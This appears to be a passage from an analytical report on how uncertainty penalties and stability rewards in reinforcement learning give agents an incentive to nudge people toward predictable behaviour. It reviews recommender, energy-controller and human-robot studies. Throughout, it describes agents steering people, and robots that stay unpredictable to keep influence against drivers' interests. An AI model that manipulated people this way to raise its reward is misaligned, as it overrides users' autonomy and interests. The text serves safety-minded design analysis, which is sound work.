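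One experiment separates the two effects. The agent has to change 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline, while the exchange rate moves at random. With 1R2R, the average result over the worst tenth of runs was 64.0 ± 1.9. Without the aversion to risk, it was 31.4 ± 4.6, although the average over all runs rose from 78.8 to 99.7. Rigter and colleagues also tried the algorithm with a single model, which removes any disagreement between models and leaves only the aversion to randomness (aleatoric uncertainty). The worst tenth then averaged 61.3 ± 3.0, so nearly all of the change in behaviour on this task came from the aversion to randomness.

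Rigter and colleagues describe their approach as "agnostic to the source of uncertainty", and argue that a bad outcome is worth avoiding whatever its cause. This seems right for currency, and also for their simulated HIV treatment, where each drug's effect varies at random and no patient wants that variation. But an assistant could improve its score by making Ines more predictable, which the agent can't do to the market. Rigter and colleagues suggest that later methods could weight uncertainty from missing data and uncertainty from randomness separately. A designer needs at least that much control when some of the randomness is a person's own choice.

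### A nudge that pays under one penalty but not the other

Suppose the outcome of an evening is +1 if Ines goes out and −1 if she stays in. The variance of the outcome is 4p(1 − p), where p is the chance that she goes out. Left alone, she goes out half the time, so the variance is 1. She goes out when it suits her, and the assistant earns an average task reward of 1.00 per evening. If the assistant nudges her, she goes out 95% of the time. The variance falls to 0.19, and the average task reward falls to 0.90 because she sometimes goes out when she would have been happier at home.

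The log contains 1,000 evenings when she is left alone and 1,000 when she is nudged. The assistant knows the average reward for each kind and subtracts λ = 0.5 times a standard deviation from it. A penalty on total uncertainty uses the standard deviation of the rewards, which is almost exactly 1 when she is left alone and 0.44 when she is nudged. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty uses the typical error of the average, √(variance/n), which is 0.032 when she is left alone and 0.014 when she is nudged.

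| Penalty on | Evenings in the log, left alone / nudged | Score if left alone | Score if nudged | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.68 | Nudge |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | Leave alone |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 4 / 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.89 | Nudge |

The penalty on total uncertainty leads the assistant to nudge Ines, as Holtman's penalty did in the earlier example. Even with unlimited data, the scores would still be 0.50 and 0.68, and the assistant would nudge her at any λ above about 0.18. With the epistemic penalty and 1,000 evenings of each sort, it would nudge her only if λ exceeded 5.6. A hundred times as much data would raise that threshold to 56.

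The last row shows that an epistemic penalty can also lead the assistant to nudge. With only four unassisted evenings in the log, the assistant is so unsure how Ines behaves when left alone that it prefers the nudged evenings, which it knows well. Its choice changes once the log holds about 22 unassisted evenings. More data reduces the pressure to nudge when that pressure comes from missing data, but not when it comes from human variability, so a test on simulated people can add data and check whether the pressure fades.

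But if the assistant starts nudging on the first night and never stops, the number of unassisted evenings in the log stays at four. An epistemic penalty can then sustain the pressure indefinitely, even though eighteen evenings without nudges would have removed the reason for it. A designer can schedule those evenings in advance, with Ines's agreement, so that collecting the data does not depend on the assistant's judgement.

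Research on exploration studies the opposite incentive, a bonus for visiting places the agent is uncertain about. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a bonus for information gained about the environment falls to zero once the agent is sure enough how the environment works. A bonus for prediction error can last forever, because a well-understood place with random outcomes keeps producing errors. The agent keeps returning to such a place for the bonus, and a penalty on prediction error would keep it away just as persistently.

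A penalty can be purely epistemic without performing worse. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) derives an equation for how much a policy's value varies across the models that are plausible given the data. Earlier equations overstated this variance because they ignored the randomness inherent in acting. The resulting offline algorithm outperformed MOPO and did about as well as some stronger methods that plan with learned models.

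### Why the split is imperfect

The law of total variance is exact, but it splits the variance of the models' forecasts, and the models can be wrong about Ines. The simplest reason is an unobserved cause. As with the rain and her journeys home, a choice that looks random may depend on something the assistant can't see, such as whether a certain friend is free. Asking Ines one question would reveal this, but an epistemic penalty gives the assistant no reason to ask. The problem is worse if the friend was abroad for the whole period of the log, because every model then confidently forecasts that she will stay in, and both parts of the variance are small even if that forecast is wrong.

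A model that is too simple also makes predictable behavior look random. Suppose Ines goes out on every dry evening when she has slept well and every wet evening when she has slept badly, but on no others. Someone who knew this could always predict whether she would go out. If the four combinations of weather and sleep are equally common, a model that only adds up separate effects of rain and sleep will estimate both effects as zero and forecast a 50% chance every evening. An ensemble of such models will agree on this forecast, so its estimate of epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero. The penalty then misses an error that a better model would have removed, and a designer who trusts the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty will wrongly conclude that Ines is unpredictable.

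Neural networks can also agree closely about situations far from anything in the log, sometimes without good reason. Lu and colleagues tested how well the penalties picked out the least accurate tenth of imagined steps and the tenth furthest from the logged data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ensemble standard deviation scored 0.90 for inaccurate steps and 0.79 for distant ones. Lu and colleagues see an advantage in confidence far from the data, because the models may be right there, which lets the agent generalise. For an assistant, it also means that a low penalty doesn't prove the log contains much about evenings like this one.

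The opposite confusion occurs even when the estimates are perfect. In the nudge example, both sorts of evening had 1,000 observations, yet the epistemic uncertainty was more than twice as large for the unassisted ones. The average of variable outcomes is harder to estimate than the average of steady ones, so the agent is penalized more for a variable person than for a steady one logged for just as long. An epistemic penalty therefore slightly favors predictable people, though this effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

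It may be part of why the two estimates tend to rise and fall together, a pattern that *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports from several earlier studies. The paper also explains why disagreement between people is a poor standard for checking the split. People may label the emotion in a photograph differently because the emotion is ambiguous, which is aleatoric uncertainty, or because the features that reveal it are hard to spot, which is epistemic uncertainty.

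*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) used such disagreement to measure aleatoric uncertainty anyway, because it had no better measure, and found no method that predicted it outstandingly well. One result useful to designers is that an estimate called Mahalanobis was uncorrelated with human disagreement but still reflected epistemic uncertainty. The paper counts this as a strength and suggests pairing such an estimate with a separate one for aleatoric uncertainty. Using the two halves of a standard formula was less successful. It made the best method of its type no better than a plain baseline at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

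A designer can run a similar check on a penalty before deployment. Among people with equally long logs, the penalty should be only slightly higher for those whose behaviour varies more. If it is much higher, the penalty is measuring variability. *VIPO* ran a complementary check, removing some of the training data in steps and tracking the uncertainty estimates in the affected region. That check used a deterministic walking robot, so it can show whether a penalty responds to missing data but not whether it also responds to variability.

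### Who bears an epistemic penalty

Even a well-measured epistemic penalty affects some people more than others. Suppose the assistant serves many people and has learned from thousands of them what happens when it nudges. With λ at 0.5 and evenings as variable as Ines's, the penalty for leaving someone alone is 0.025 if the log holds 400 of their unassisted evenings, and 0.25 if it holds four. In the example above, the assistant would leave the long-standing user alone and nudge the newcomer. It would also tend to nudge people who share a device, work irregular hours or switch off logging when they can, none of which has anything to do with whether they need a nudge.

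Some recommender systems estimate uncertainty from how closely a person resembles others. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *ROLeR*, infer how a user would respond to an item from the responses of that user's nearest neighbours, and use the distance to those neighbours as the penalty. This makes sense statistically because distant neighbours are a poor guide, but it also makes the penalty largest for people whose tastes few others share. Subtracting the same amount from every item's score leaves the ranking for such a person unchanged, whereas a penalty that varies by item will tend to favour whatever similar users have already tried.

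### A recommender whose caution made it narrower

The best direct evidence of what an uncertainty penalty does when the world model is a model of people comes from a study of video recommendation. In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that such a penalty would make popular material more dominant. This is an example of the Matthew effect, the tendency of the rich to get richer. An old recommender shows some categories far more than others, so the log contains more data about them. A new recommender trained on that log with an uncertainty penalty then favors those categories because its predictions about them are less uncertain.

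They first looked for signs that this matters to users. In a month of logs from 27,285 users of a short-video app, and in logs from about 120,000 users of a music service, they compared people who watched or listened about equally often. In nearly every group, people whose material was more repetitive on a given day were less likely to return the next day. Nobody randomised what people saw or heard, so this is only a correlation. Boredom may drive people away, or people who are already losing interest may stop looking for anything new.

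For the main experiment, Gao and colleagues built simulated users from two datasets. KuaiRec records how 1,411 people responded to each of 3,327 videos, so there is a real response for any recommendation. KuaiRand is sparser, but it includes about 1.2 million randomly chosen recommendations, which the researchers used to fill in the missing responses. The reward was the fraction of the video watched in KuaiRec and a click in KuaiRand. A session ended after 30 videos, or earlier if a new video shared a category with any of the previous four.

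They trained a world model of users' responses on separate logs and then trained several recommenders inside it. One used the model with no penalty. Another subtracted MOPO's penalty. Their own method, DORL, kept that penalty and added an entropy term, so that its reward was

r̂ − λ₁P_U + λ₂P_E, with P_E = H(π_β(·|s)) − log|A|.

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, P_U is the uncertainty penalty, π_β is the logging policy, H is entropy and |A| is the number of videos. To estimate the entropy, the method takes the last few videos in a session, finds every place in the logs where the same videos appear together, and counts which videos the old recommender showed next.

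The term depends on the current state and not on the next recommendation, so it affects the agent's choices only through planning. The agent learns to avoid recommendations that lead to states where the old recommender had shown little variety, regardless of how varied users' behaviour was. In Ines's case, the equivalent term would favour situations in which the old reminder app had made many different suggestions, whether or not she had acted on them.

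The share in the table is the proportion of recommendations that come from dominant categories, meaning the most popular categories, which together cover 80% of the items in the training data.

| Dataset and method | Share from dominant categories | Reward per video | Videos per session | Reward per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec, no penalty | 0.362 ± 0.047 | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 15.6 ± 1.6 | 12.0 ± 1.3 |
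| KuaiRec, MOPO's penalty | 0.479 ± 0.062 | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 12.8 ± 1.9 | 11.4 ± 1.8 |
| KuaiRec, with entropy term | 0.379 ± 0.015 | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 26.7 ± 3.4 | 20.5 ± 2.7 |
| KuaiRand, no penalty | 0.306 ± 0.040 | 0.43 ± 0.02 | 25.3 ± 1.8 | 10.9 ± 0.9 |
| KuaiRand, MOPO's penalty | 0.343 ± 0.029 | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 25.0 ± 1.9 | 10.9 ± 1.0 |
| KuaiRand, with entropy term | 0.296 ± 0.036 | 0.43 ± 0.02 | 27.6 ± 2.1 | 11.9 ± 1.0 |

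On KuaiRec, MOPO's penalty raised the dominant categories' share from 36% to 48%. It also led to recommendations of videos that people watched for longer, which would have looked like an improvement if judged one video at a time. But sessions were shorter, and total reward was slightly lower, though the difference was well within the spread. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues found that reward per video and the dominant categories' share both rose as they increased λ.

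The entropy term brought the share back to 38%, about where it had been with no penalty. That share can hardly explain the much higher total reward, since the recommender with no penalty had a slightly lower share and earned only 12.0. The reward rose because sessions lasted about 27 videos instead of 16, which suggests that the term did more to spread categories out within a session than to move recommendations away from popular ones. The term also had a large weight on KuaiRec, where the chosen λ₂ was a hundred times λ₁.

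The differences on KuaiRand are much smaller. MOPO's penalty raised the dominant share by less than four percentage points, with spreads of three and four points, and left the total reward unchanged. The entropy term added about 0.9 to a reward with a spread of about 1.0. The study's evidence that pessimism narrows recommendations therefore comes from its KuaiRec results.

Methods that work without a world model did far worse. BCQ, which keeps to actions that the logging policy would plausibly have taken, drew 99.8% of its KuaiRand recommendations from dominant categories, and its sessions ended after about two videos. Gao and colleagues attribute these methods' poor results to sparse logs, which make it very hard for an agent to learn at what point people leave.

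### How far the result reaches

The researchers programmed the simulated users to leave when categories repeat, so a recommender that avoids repetition is bound to do well. Gao and colleagues varied the rule and found that other planning methods could beat DORL when the window shrank from four videos to one. The retention data give the rule some support, but they don't establish that people leave after one repeated category in five videos. The rule has less bearing on the dominant share, which measures what each recommender showed. So the rise in that share from 36% to 48% is better evidence about caution than the jump in total reward is about user satisfaction.

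It is also unclear from the study which kind of uncertainty caused the narrowing. Gao and colleagues say their penalty covers both epistemic uncertainty, measured by disagreement between models, and aleatoric uncertainty, measured by predicted variance. But their formula contains only the largest variance that any one model predicts. A video may therefore lose reward because few people have seen it, or because many have and their reactions differ widely. Gao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to rarity, which is plausible because rare items are hard to predict, but a divisive video with plenty of data would lose reward too. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a penalty only on disagreement between models.

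For a designer worried about steering, the most important limit is that the simulated users' tastes never change. Each user has a fixed response to every video and can react to a narrow selection only by leaving. The experiment measures what the recommender showed people, and it demonstrates that a cautious agent will offer less variety when variety is uncertain, which is avoidance. It can't show whether such an agent would also narrow people's tastes and benefit from the easier predictions.

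### What later recommenders changed

Later work has mostly tried to improve the predictions rather than question the penalty. In *ROLeR*, Zhang and colleagues found that DORL made large errors in predicting reward on KuaiRec at every level of reward, and argued that neither caution nor exploration can make up for poor reward estimates. In *DARLR*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) object that designers usually compute the penalty once and don't update it as the recommender learns. Their system repeatedly selects a set of reference users for each person, revises its estimate of what that person likes, and adjusts the penalty to match. They keep DORL's entropy term because it works. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model as its world model and adds its own mechanisms for diversity. It reports higher rewards per session than earlier methods on all three of its datasets,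 including KuaiRand.

If the penalty measures missing knowledge, better predictions should shrink it for rare items and so weaken the agent's preference for popular ones. To the extent that the penalty measures how much people's reactions differ, better predictions won't shrink it.

Xia, Peng and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, produce variety more directly. A language model picks the next categories based on those the user has recently seen, and a reinforcement learning agent then chooses items from them. On a simulator built from KuaiRand, this earned a reward of 12.3 ± 0.5 per session, against 9.8 ± 0.5 for the best alternative. On KuaiRec it earned 10.5 ± 0.5 against 9.2 ± 0.7. Sessions had a maximum of 20 rounds with six items each, so these figures are not comparable with DORL's. The simulated users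 again leave sooner when categories repeat, and the gains come from longer sessions. On KuaiRec, several rivals earned more per round. However, this approach produces variety without first having to decide which kind of uncertainty to penalise.

Recommendations can be narrow even without pessimism. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined three recommenders that generate an item's code piece by piece, as a language model generates text. None used an uncertainty penalty, yet the most popular fifth of items filled more than 97% of their recommendation lists. Enlarging the language model inside one of them from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters did not help. The paper attributes the problem to ordinary training, in which the codes of rare items mostly appear as wrong answers, so the model learns to make those items less likely to be recommended to almost everyone.

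If an assistant's suggestions become repetitive, its designer can't assume that the penalty is the cause, and removing the penalty may change nothing. Gao and colleagues could attribute part of the narrowing on KuaiRec to the penalty because they trained recommenders with and without it on the same world model. Adding a version that penalises only disagreement would take one more training run.

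## Spotting rewards that make people's behaviour more stable

Designers add the penalties described so far to protect an agent from its own mistakes, and any pressure on people to become predictable is a side effect. Other reward functions directly reward steadiness, usually for a good reason such as faster learning or fewer collisions. Anyone who can read the formula can spot this incentive before training begins.

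### Paying an agent for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only reward was for being in familiar states. The name stands for surprise-minimising reinforcement learning. The agent fits a probability density to the states it has visited so far in the episode, and its reward for reaching the next state sₜ is

r(sₜ) = log pₜ₋₁(sₜ),

where pₜ₋₁ is the density just before sₜ arrives. This is the negative of surprise, so common states score well and rare ones score badly. The agent then adds sₜ to its record and refits the density.

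An agent can raise this reward by going to states that are already common. It can also change which states are common, for example by staying somewhere new until the density there rises. Berseth and colleagues let the agent plan for this by including the density's parameters in the policy's observations. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and the doors to a safe room moved between episodes. With an added bonus for exploring, the agent learned to search for the doors, even though searching brought more surprise at first and much less only later. An assistant with this reward could likewise have reason to disrupt Ines's routine for a month if the new routine would be more regular.

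Agents rewarded only for familiarity learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, dodge fireballs in a shooting game and keep a simulated humanoid robot from falling. Disorder builds up by itself in all of these settings, so keeping things steady takes skill. The same reward can produce nothing useful where little happens anyway. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) notes that surprise minimisation leads to inactivity in a static maze.

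*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns whether to minimise or maximise surprise, guided by a signal of how well it can control the entropy around it. That signal seems sensible for games but would be a poor one for an assistant, because the entropy an assistant can control includes the variety in the lives of people who take its suggestions.

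Once the log holds thousands of Ines's journeys home, a penalty on epistemic uncertainty alone gives the assistant almost no reason to change how she travels. Under SMiRL, if she is equally likely to take the tram or walk, each journey still reduces the assistant's reward by 1 bit on average. The assistant could avoid that loss on every future journey by getting her to take the tram every time.

For a continuous quantity, such as the time Ines gets home, the agent can always gain by making it more predictable. If the density is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average reward is −log σ plus a constant. Halving the standard deviation of her arrival times from 60 minutes to 30 adds 0.69 to the reward, and so does halving it from two minutes to one. With a penalty on the standard deviation itself, each halving would at least gain the agent less as her days became more regular.

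Berseth and colleagues also add the familiarity reward to an ordinary task reward, as r_task + αr_SMiRL, which is the form a designer is most likely to meet. They suggest that this might compensate for a badly specified task reward by discouraging unusual behaviour that the designer probably did not intend. That is a reasonable hope for a robot near a cliff, but less reasonable when the unusual behaviour is Ines's, because most of the new things she tries are neither accidents nor the result of a badly specified reward.

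### A controller that sets energy prices

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) added the SMiRL reward to a controller that sets electricity prices for simulated office workers, who shift their use away from expensive hours. In each one-day step, the controller receives the utility's prices, sets its own prices for the workers, and gets more reward when their consumption costs the building less.

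The density covers the workers' consumption in each hour, so the bonus depends directly on what people do. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the controller's surprise amounts to an incentive to "minimize peoples' change in energy usage across days", and they consider some stability desirable for the workers as well as the controller.

The controller converged after about 50,000 steps with the bonus and about 110,000 without it, reaching the same final energy reward in both cases. With the bonus, consumption varied less from day to day throughout training. It also clustered just before peak-price hours.

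Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such bunching would be bad for the grid at scale. They blame the energy reward, which doesn't penalise new peaks, rather than the bonus. That is fair, but they also explain that the bunching is how the controller got steady outcomes. The simulated workers reliably move their consumption when prices are high, so the controller learned to rely on this. When several patterns of behaviour earn the same task reward, even a small stability bonus can decide between them, and it will favour whichever is easiest to repeat, whether that routine is convenient or awkward.

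The bonus worked best when its weight, α, was about 0.12. At 0.01 it made no noticeable difference, and at 0.25 or more the controller settled on a worse policy than it found with no bonus at all. Even small weights can have a large effect because the energy reward depends on the logarithm of the total cost, and the bonus depends on the logarithm of the standard deviation in each hour. With α at 0.12, halving the spread of consumption in a single hour raises the reward as much as cutting the whole day's bill by 8%. With α at 0.25, it is equivalent to a 16% cut.

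It is harder to say how much of the steadiness came from the workers. Their consumption responds to prices, so a controller that varies its prices less will produce steadier consumption even if the workers are no different. Arnold and colleagues attribute some of the instability under the ordinary controller to its continued exploration. The simulation, which involved no real workers, is good evidence that a familiarity bonus can speed up learning and reduce variation in what people do, but weak evidence that such a controller would suppress variety that people bring with them.

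### Paying a robot when its partner stays the same

A robot that learns alongside a partner has a harder task if the partner keeps changing approach. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) propose that the robot influence the partner to stop changing. They call their method Stable Influencing of Latent Intent (SILI).

The robot and its partner meet repeatedly. In most of the tasks, the partner keeps to one strategy during each meeting and may switch before the next, depending on what the robot did. The robot can't observe the strategy. Instead, a neural network turns the record of one meeting into an estimate, z, of the partner's strategy in the next. A second network uses z to predict what will happen and what reward the robot will get, and the errors in those predictions train both networks. The robot's reward is

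R_total = (1 − β)R_task + βR_stable, with R_stable = −d(zʲ, zʲ⁻¹),

where d is the distance between the estimates for meetings j and j − 1. In most of the experiments the estimates fall into separate categories, so R_stable is 0 if the category stays the same and −1 if it changes. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.5.

Suppose an assistant with this reward gets a task reward of 0.8 per evening when it leaves Ines alone, and she switches to a different kind of evening 40% of the time. If it steers her, its task reward is 0.6 and she switches 5% of the time. With β at 0.5, the total reward is 0.20 for leaving her alone and 0.28 for steering her. The assistant would steer her at any β above about 0.36, even though doing so lowers its task reward by a quarter.

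In the driving task, a robot drives a fast car that has to pass a slow one on a three-lane road with an obstacle ahead in the centre lane. The robot loses a point for a collision. If it moves left early enough, the slow driver goes right at the next meeting. Otherwise, the slow driver cuts into whichever lane the robot used last time. With SILI, the robot learned to pass early on the left every time, and Wang and colleagues report that it learned to avoid all collisions only with SILI.

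In the reaching task, a robot arm tries to get as close as it can to one of three places on a table, without knowing which one its partner has chosen. The partner keeps the same choice next time if the arm finishes above a certain height. Wang and colleagues compare this to a robot waiter that puts food on a dish and then draws back its arm to avoid intimidating the diner. SILI learned to lift the arm, and did about as well as an agent that knew the partner's choice.

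These partners follow short scripts, and each script gives the robot a way to keep the partner's strategy from changing. Real people may not respond this way, or may resent being influenced. Wang and colleagues say that stabilising should not reduce the task reward in the long run if the partner settles on a strategy at least as good as any other. But "good" here means good for the robot, because the formula leaves out what the partner gains or loses.

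### What an informed agent does instead

The behaviour of Oracle, Wang and colleagues' agent that knows its partner's true strategy, helps to explain why SILI steers its partner. In the reaching task, Oracle earned about as much as SILI without stabilising its partner. The same happened in a chase where the target hides at one of three points on a circle. When the target could hide anywhere on the circle, Oracle learned to stabilise the target but sometimes let the stability lapse, and lost little or no reward by doing so.

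In these tasks, a changing partner did little harm to an agent that knew about the changes, but it hurt SILI, which did not know the partner's strategy. SILI solved this by steering the partner towards a stable strategy, although information about the partner's strategy would have worked as well.

A designer can run the same comparison on an assistant. One version learns in the usual way, and another is given Ines's actual plan for each evening. If the informed version earns as much reward without steering her, the designer should look for an acceptable way to get that information, perhaps by asking her. If it steers her just as much, the incentive to steer probably comes from the task reward.

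The comparison fails in one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, Detour Speaker-Listener. A speaker knows which of three places the listening robot should go to and sends it a message, but may change the code that links messages to places. If the robot takes a detour past the speaker, the code stays the same. SILI clearly outperformed Oracle in this task. Oracle knew which code the speaker was using, but still had to learn what the messages meant in each code while the codes kept changing. An informed agent is a fair benchmark only if it can use its information, so a designer should give it time to learn how to respond to each strategy before comparing the two agents.

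The same task shows that a stability bonus can keep an agent steering another's behaviour when the task reward alone would not. SILI learned to keep the code stable after about 250 meetings, even though this required a detour, and then learned the task well. LILI, an earlier method without the bonus, learned to keep the code stable after about 1,250 meetings, but soon stopped because doing so initially lowered its task reward.

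Removing the bonus does not guarantee that an agent won't influence people. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) designed LILI to maximise its task reward over many interactions, and influence emerged without a separate reward for it. In a chase around a circle, it sometimes overshot or undershot on purpose, which kept the target near the robot's starting point. In air hockey between two robot arms, the blocking robot received extra reward for saves on the left, and it got its opponent to shoot left 41% of the time instead of a third. Xie and colleagues had hoped to test this on people but found the policy too brittle. They instead tested a version that did not account for its influence on later shots, and it blocked 29 of 40 shots against a person.

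In one of the chases, Wang and colleagues tried stability weights (β) from 0 to 1. The robot stabilised its partner whenever β was at least 0.4, and its task reward was highest between 0.4 and 0.8. With β at 1, it stabilised the partner and ignored the task. They found that reducing β during training can work well, because the robot first stabilises its partner and then learns how to respond. A designer who inspects only the final reward function could find no stability term, even though the robot had already learned to stabilise its partner.

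### The case for shared conventions

Some stability benefits everyone involved. Two drivers who both know that faster cars pass on the left can avoid each other without thinking about it, and neither cares much which side they settled on. Wang and colleagues mainly study cases like this, where several strategies are equally good and the partner wavers between them. Holding the partner to one strategy can then prevent collisions with almost no downside.

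*NestRL* (2026) adds that an agent can't avoid influencing a person who is adapting to it. If a robot treats its partner as fixed, each may keep adjusting to the other, and the team may never settle on a convention. It recommends that the robot model how the partner adapts and steer the team towards a stable, shared way of working. This is a good argument against an agent that ignores its own influence, but it doesn't establish which convention the team should reach or whether its members find that convention acceptable.

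A robot can also settle on a convention too soon. According to *ConventionPlay* (2026), earlier methods commit to the first convention that works, even when the partner could manage a better one. The paper's agent first tests whether its partner will follow it to a better convention. When the partner was fixed on the least valuable convention, the agent took three to six time steps to adopt it, while most other methods took one to three. The agent did increasingly well with partners who could adapt.

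A penalty for every change of strategy discourages that kind of testing more than it discourages a single lasting improvement. With β at 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, SILI's formula favours a one-time switch that raises the task reward by more than 0.1 per meeting, once the agent knows about it. But the agent has to find that switch first, and it loses a point of R_stable whenever an experiment changes the partner's strategy, plus another if the partner changes back.

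An agent that adapts quickly needs less stability from its partner. *CooT* (2025) describes an agent that learns a partner's habits from their recent games together. After a few episodes of the cooking game *Overcooked*, the researchers suddenly replaced its partner with one that had different preferences. The agent recovered within six episodes, and in 3.67 on average. The partners were simulated, and six bad episodes would matter more on a road than in a game. Still, where a few mistakes do little harm, this result weakens the case for stabilising the partner.

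### Making the agent predictable instead

The burden of being predictable can also fall on the agent. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, call their version of this Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning, or PARL. Their agent maximises

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − k·h,

where k is a weight and h is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the agent's next state for someone who knows its path so far. The purpose is to help people and other robots anticipate the agent. An assistant designed in this spirit would send its suggestions at the same time each day and leave Ines to answer them however she liked.

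On a simulated highway, the PARL agent slowed down and stopped overtaking. With k at 0.5, its average speed fell from 5.62 to 5.06 and its reward per step from about 0.77 to 0.71. Its total reward rose from 18.9 to 21.0 because it drove for longer before an episode ended. At a roundabout, it kept a constant high speed to get through quickly, since the roundabout was the main source of complexity. That may be easy to predict, but other drivers might not like it.

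To make learning practical, Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace h in PARL's formula with the uncertainty about the next state given the current state *and the agent's action*. In a world with no randomness, this quantity is zero for every policy, even one that picks its actions at random. The penalty therefore measures only the randomness of the agent's surroundings. If the state includes where other drivers are or what Ines does next, the agent can lower the penalty by avoiding people or by making them more regular, which is the incentive PARL was supposed to replace. A designer can prevent most of this by applying the penalty only to the agent's own outputs, such as the timing of its reminders.

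Jarne Ornia and colleagues also point out a difference from SMiRL. An agent that moves back and forth between two places on a fixed schedule is almost perfectly predictable, so its entropy rate is close to zero. SMiRL would still penalise it, because the record of where it has been is split evenly between the two places.

### Robots that keep their influence over time

An agent that influences people's behaviour can lose that influence over time. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025), people shared simulated roads with an autonomous car designed to slow them down, on the assumption that a driver would always respond to the same manoeuvre in the same way. At first people yielded to it. Over 36 encounters, the 45 online participants increasingly chose to pass, and the 10 who drove with a steering wheel got further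 along the road. The main exception was the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded in the first place.

Sagheb and colleagues then built robots that allow for this adaptation. One was a drone that crossed the paths of 11 people as they carried blocks across a room. Its reward included a bonus for the person's uncertainty about what the drone was trying to achieve. In practice, it switched at random between crossing aggressively and giving way early. Over 25 crossings, it had to back off for much less time than a drone without the bonus.

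In a final study, 20 people drove alongside three versions of the autonomous car, meeting each one 60 times. The version that modelled how drivers adapt slowed them down more than the others did, and its influence lasted. Participants rated it harder to predict and said they had to change their driving more. Adding random noise to the ordinary car did not have the same effect, so unpredictability alone doesn't explain the result.

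The samples are small and consist mostly of young men from one university. The car's reward also went up when people made less progress, while the participants scored points for making more, so the lasting influence worked against their interests, which makes the finding more worrying for a designer. Elsewhere, people escaped the pressure by learning what to expect from the robot, but here the most successful robots prevented them from doing so. Under PARL, the agent is supposed to be predictable to people, whereas a robot built to keep its influence may do best by predicting people while staying unpredictable to them.

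*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) criticises an earlier version of the unpredictable-robot method for assuming that people always give their best response to a robot that leads. BAIT also aims for long-lasting influence, which it pursues by shaping people's beliefs with a method fast enough to run in real time.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where their next move will show what they want. An assistant could do something similar by offering Ines a swim and a concert on the same evening to see which she prefers. This reduces uncertainty about her without making her behaviour more regular, and the assistant has no reason to keep steering her once it knows the answer. It is still steering, though, and Ines may object if nobody tells her that the choice was a test.

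### Signs in a reward specification

A *state-density bonus* rewards the agent according to log p(s) or how often it has visited similar states. Designers may call it familiarity, surprise minimisation or an intrinsic reward. The main thing to check is whether s contains anything a person does, as it did in the office simulation. The data the density starts from also matters. Berseth and colleagues sped up a walking robot's training by starting its density from examples of walking. If an assistant's density started from Ines's log, the bonus would reward it for restoring her old habits.

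A *strategy-change penalty* compares two successive estimates of what someone is doing or wants. In SILI's formula, the penalty is the distance between the estimates zʲ and zʲ⁻¹. The estimate may have a neutral name, such as "context" or "user embedding", and the designer may describe the penalty's purpose as reducing non-stationarity, meaning changes in the environment that the agent has to learn from. If the environment includes a person, some of those changes happen because she changes her mind.

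A *variance penalty on human actions* reduces the agent's reward in proportion to the predicted spread in something a person controls, such as whether she accepts a booking or when she arrives. Holtman's factory example has this form, and so does any uncertainty penalty that includes aleatoric uncertainty about people.

These terms take different values for the same person. Suppose Ines either swims or climbs each Tuesday, and the assistant's model is given what she did the week before. The table gives the average loss per Tuesday over a long period. The density bonus is in bits, and the variance is calculated with swimming as 0 and climbing as 1.

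| Ines's Tuesdays | State-density bonus | Strategy-change penalty | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swims | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims for six months, then climbs for six | 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Alternates every week | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decides by tossing a coin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The density bonus falls whenever behaviour varies, even if the assistant can predict the variation perfectly. The strategy-change penalty is largest for strict alternation, which is easy to predict. Only the variance penalty is limited to what the model can't predict. But all three favour the woman who always swims, and all three would reward an assistant for making the coin-tosser behave as she does.

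Deleting the person's actions from the formula may not be enough. Berseth and colleagues stress that a surprise-minimising agent's behaviour depends heavily on what its state includes. If a designer drops Ines's evenings from the density and keeps only harmless-looking variables, such as the number of calendar changes or the temperature of her flat, those variables still depend on when she goes out. For every variable in a stability term, a designer should therefore ask whether a person's choices can change it, and whether the agent can influence those choices.

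## Checking whether a forecaster or adviser gains by changing people

A reward can be higher when people are predictable, even if it contains no term for stability. Suppose the assistant no longer books, reminds or nudges. It only tells Ines how likely she is to do something, and its reward depends only on how accurate those forecasts are. Ines reads the forecasts, so they may still affect what she does.

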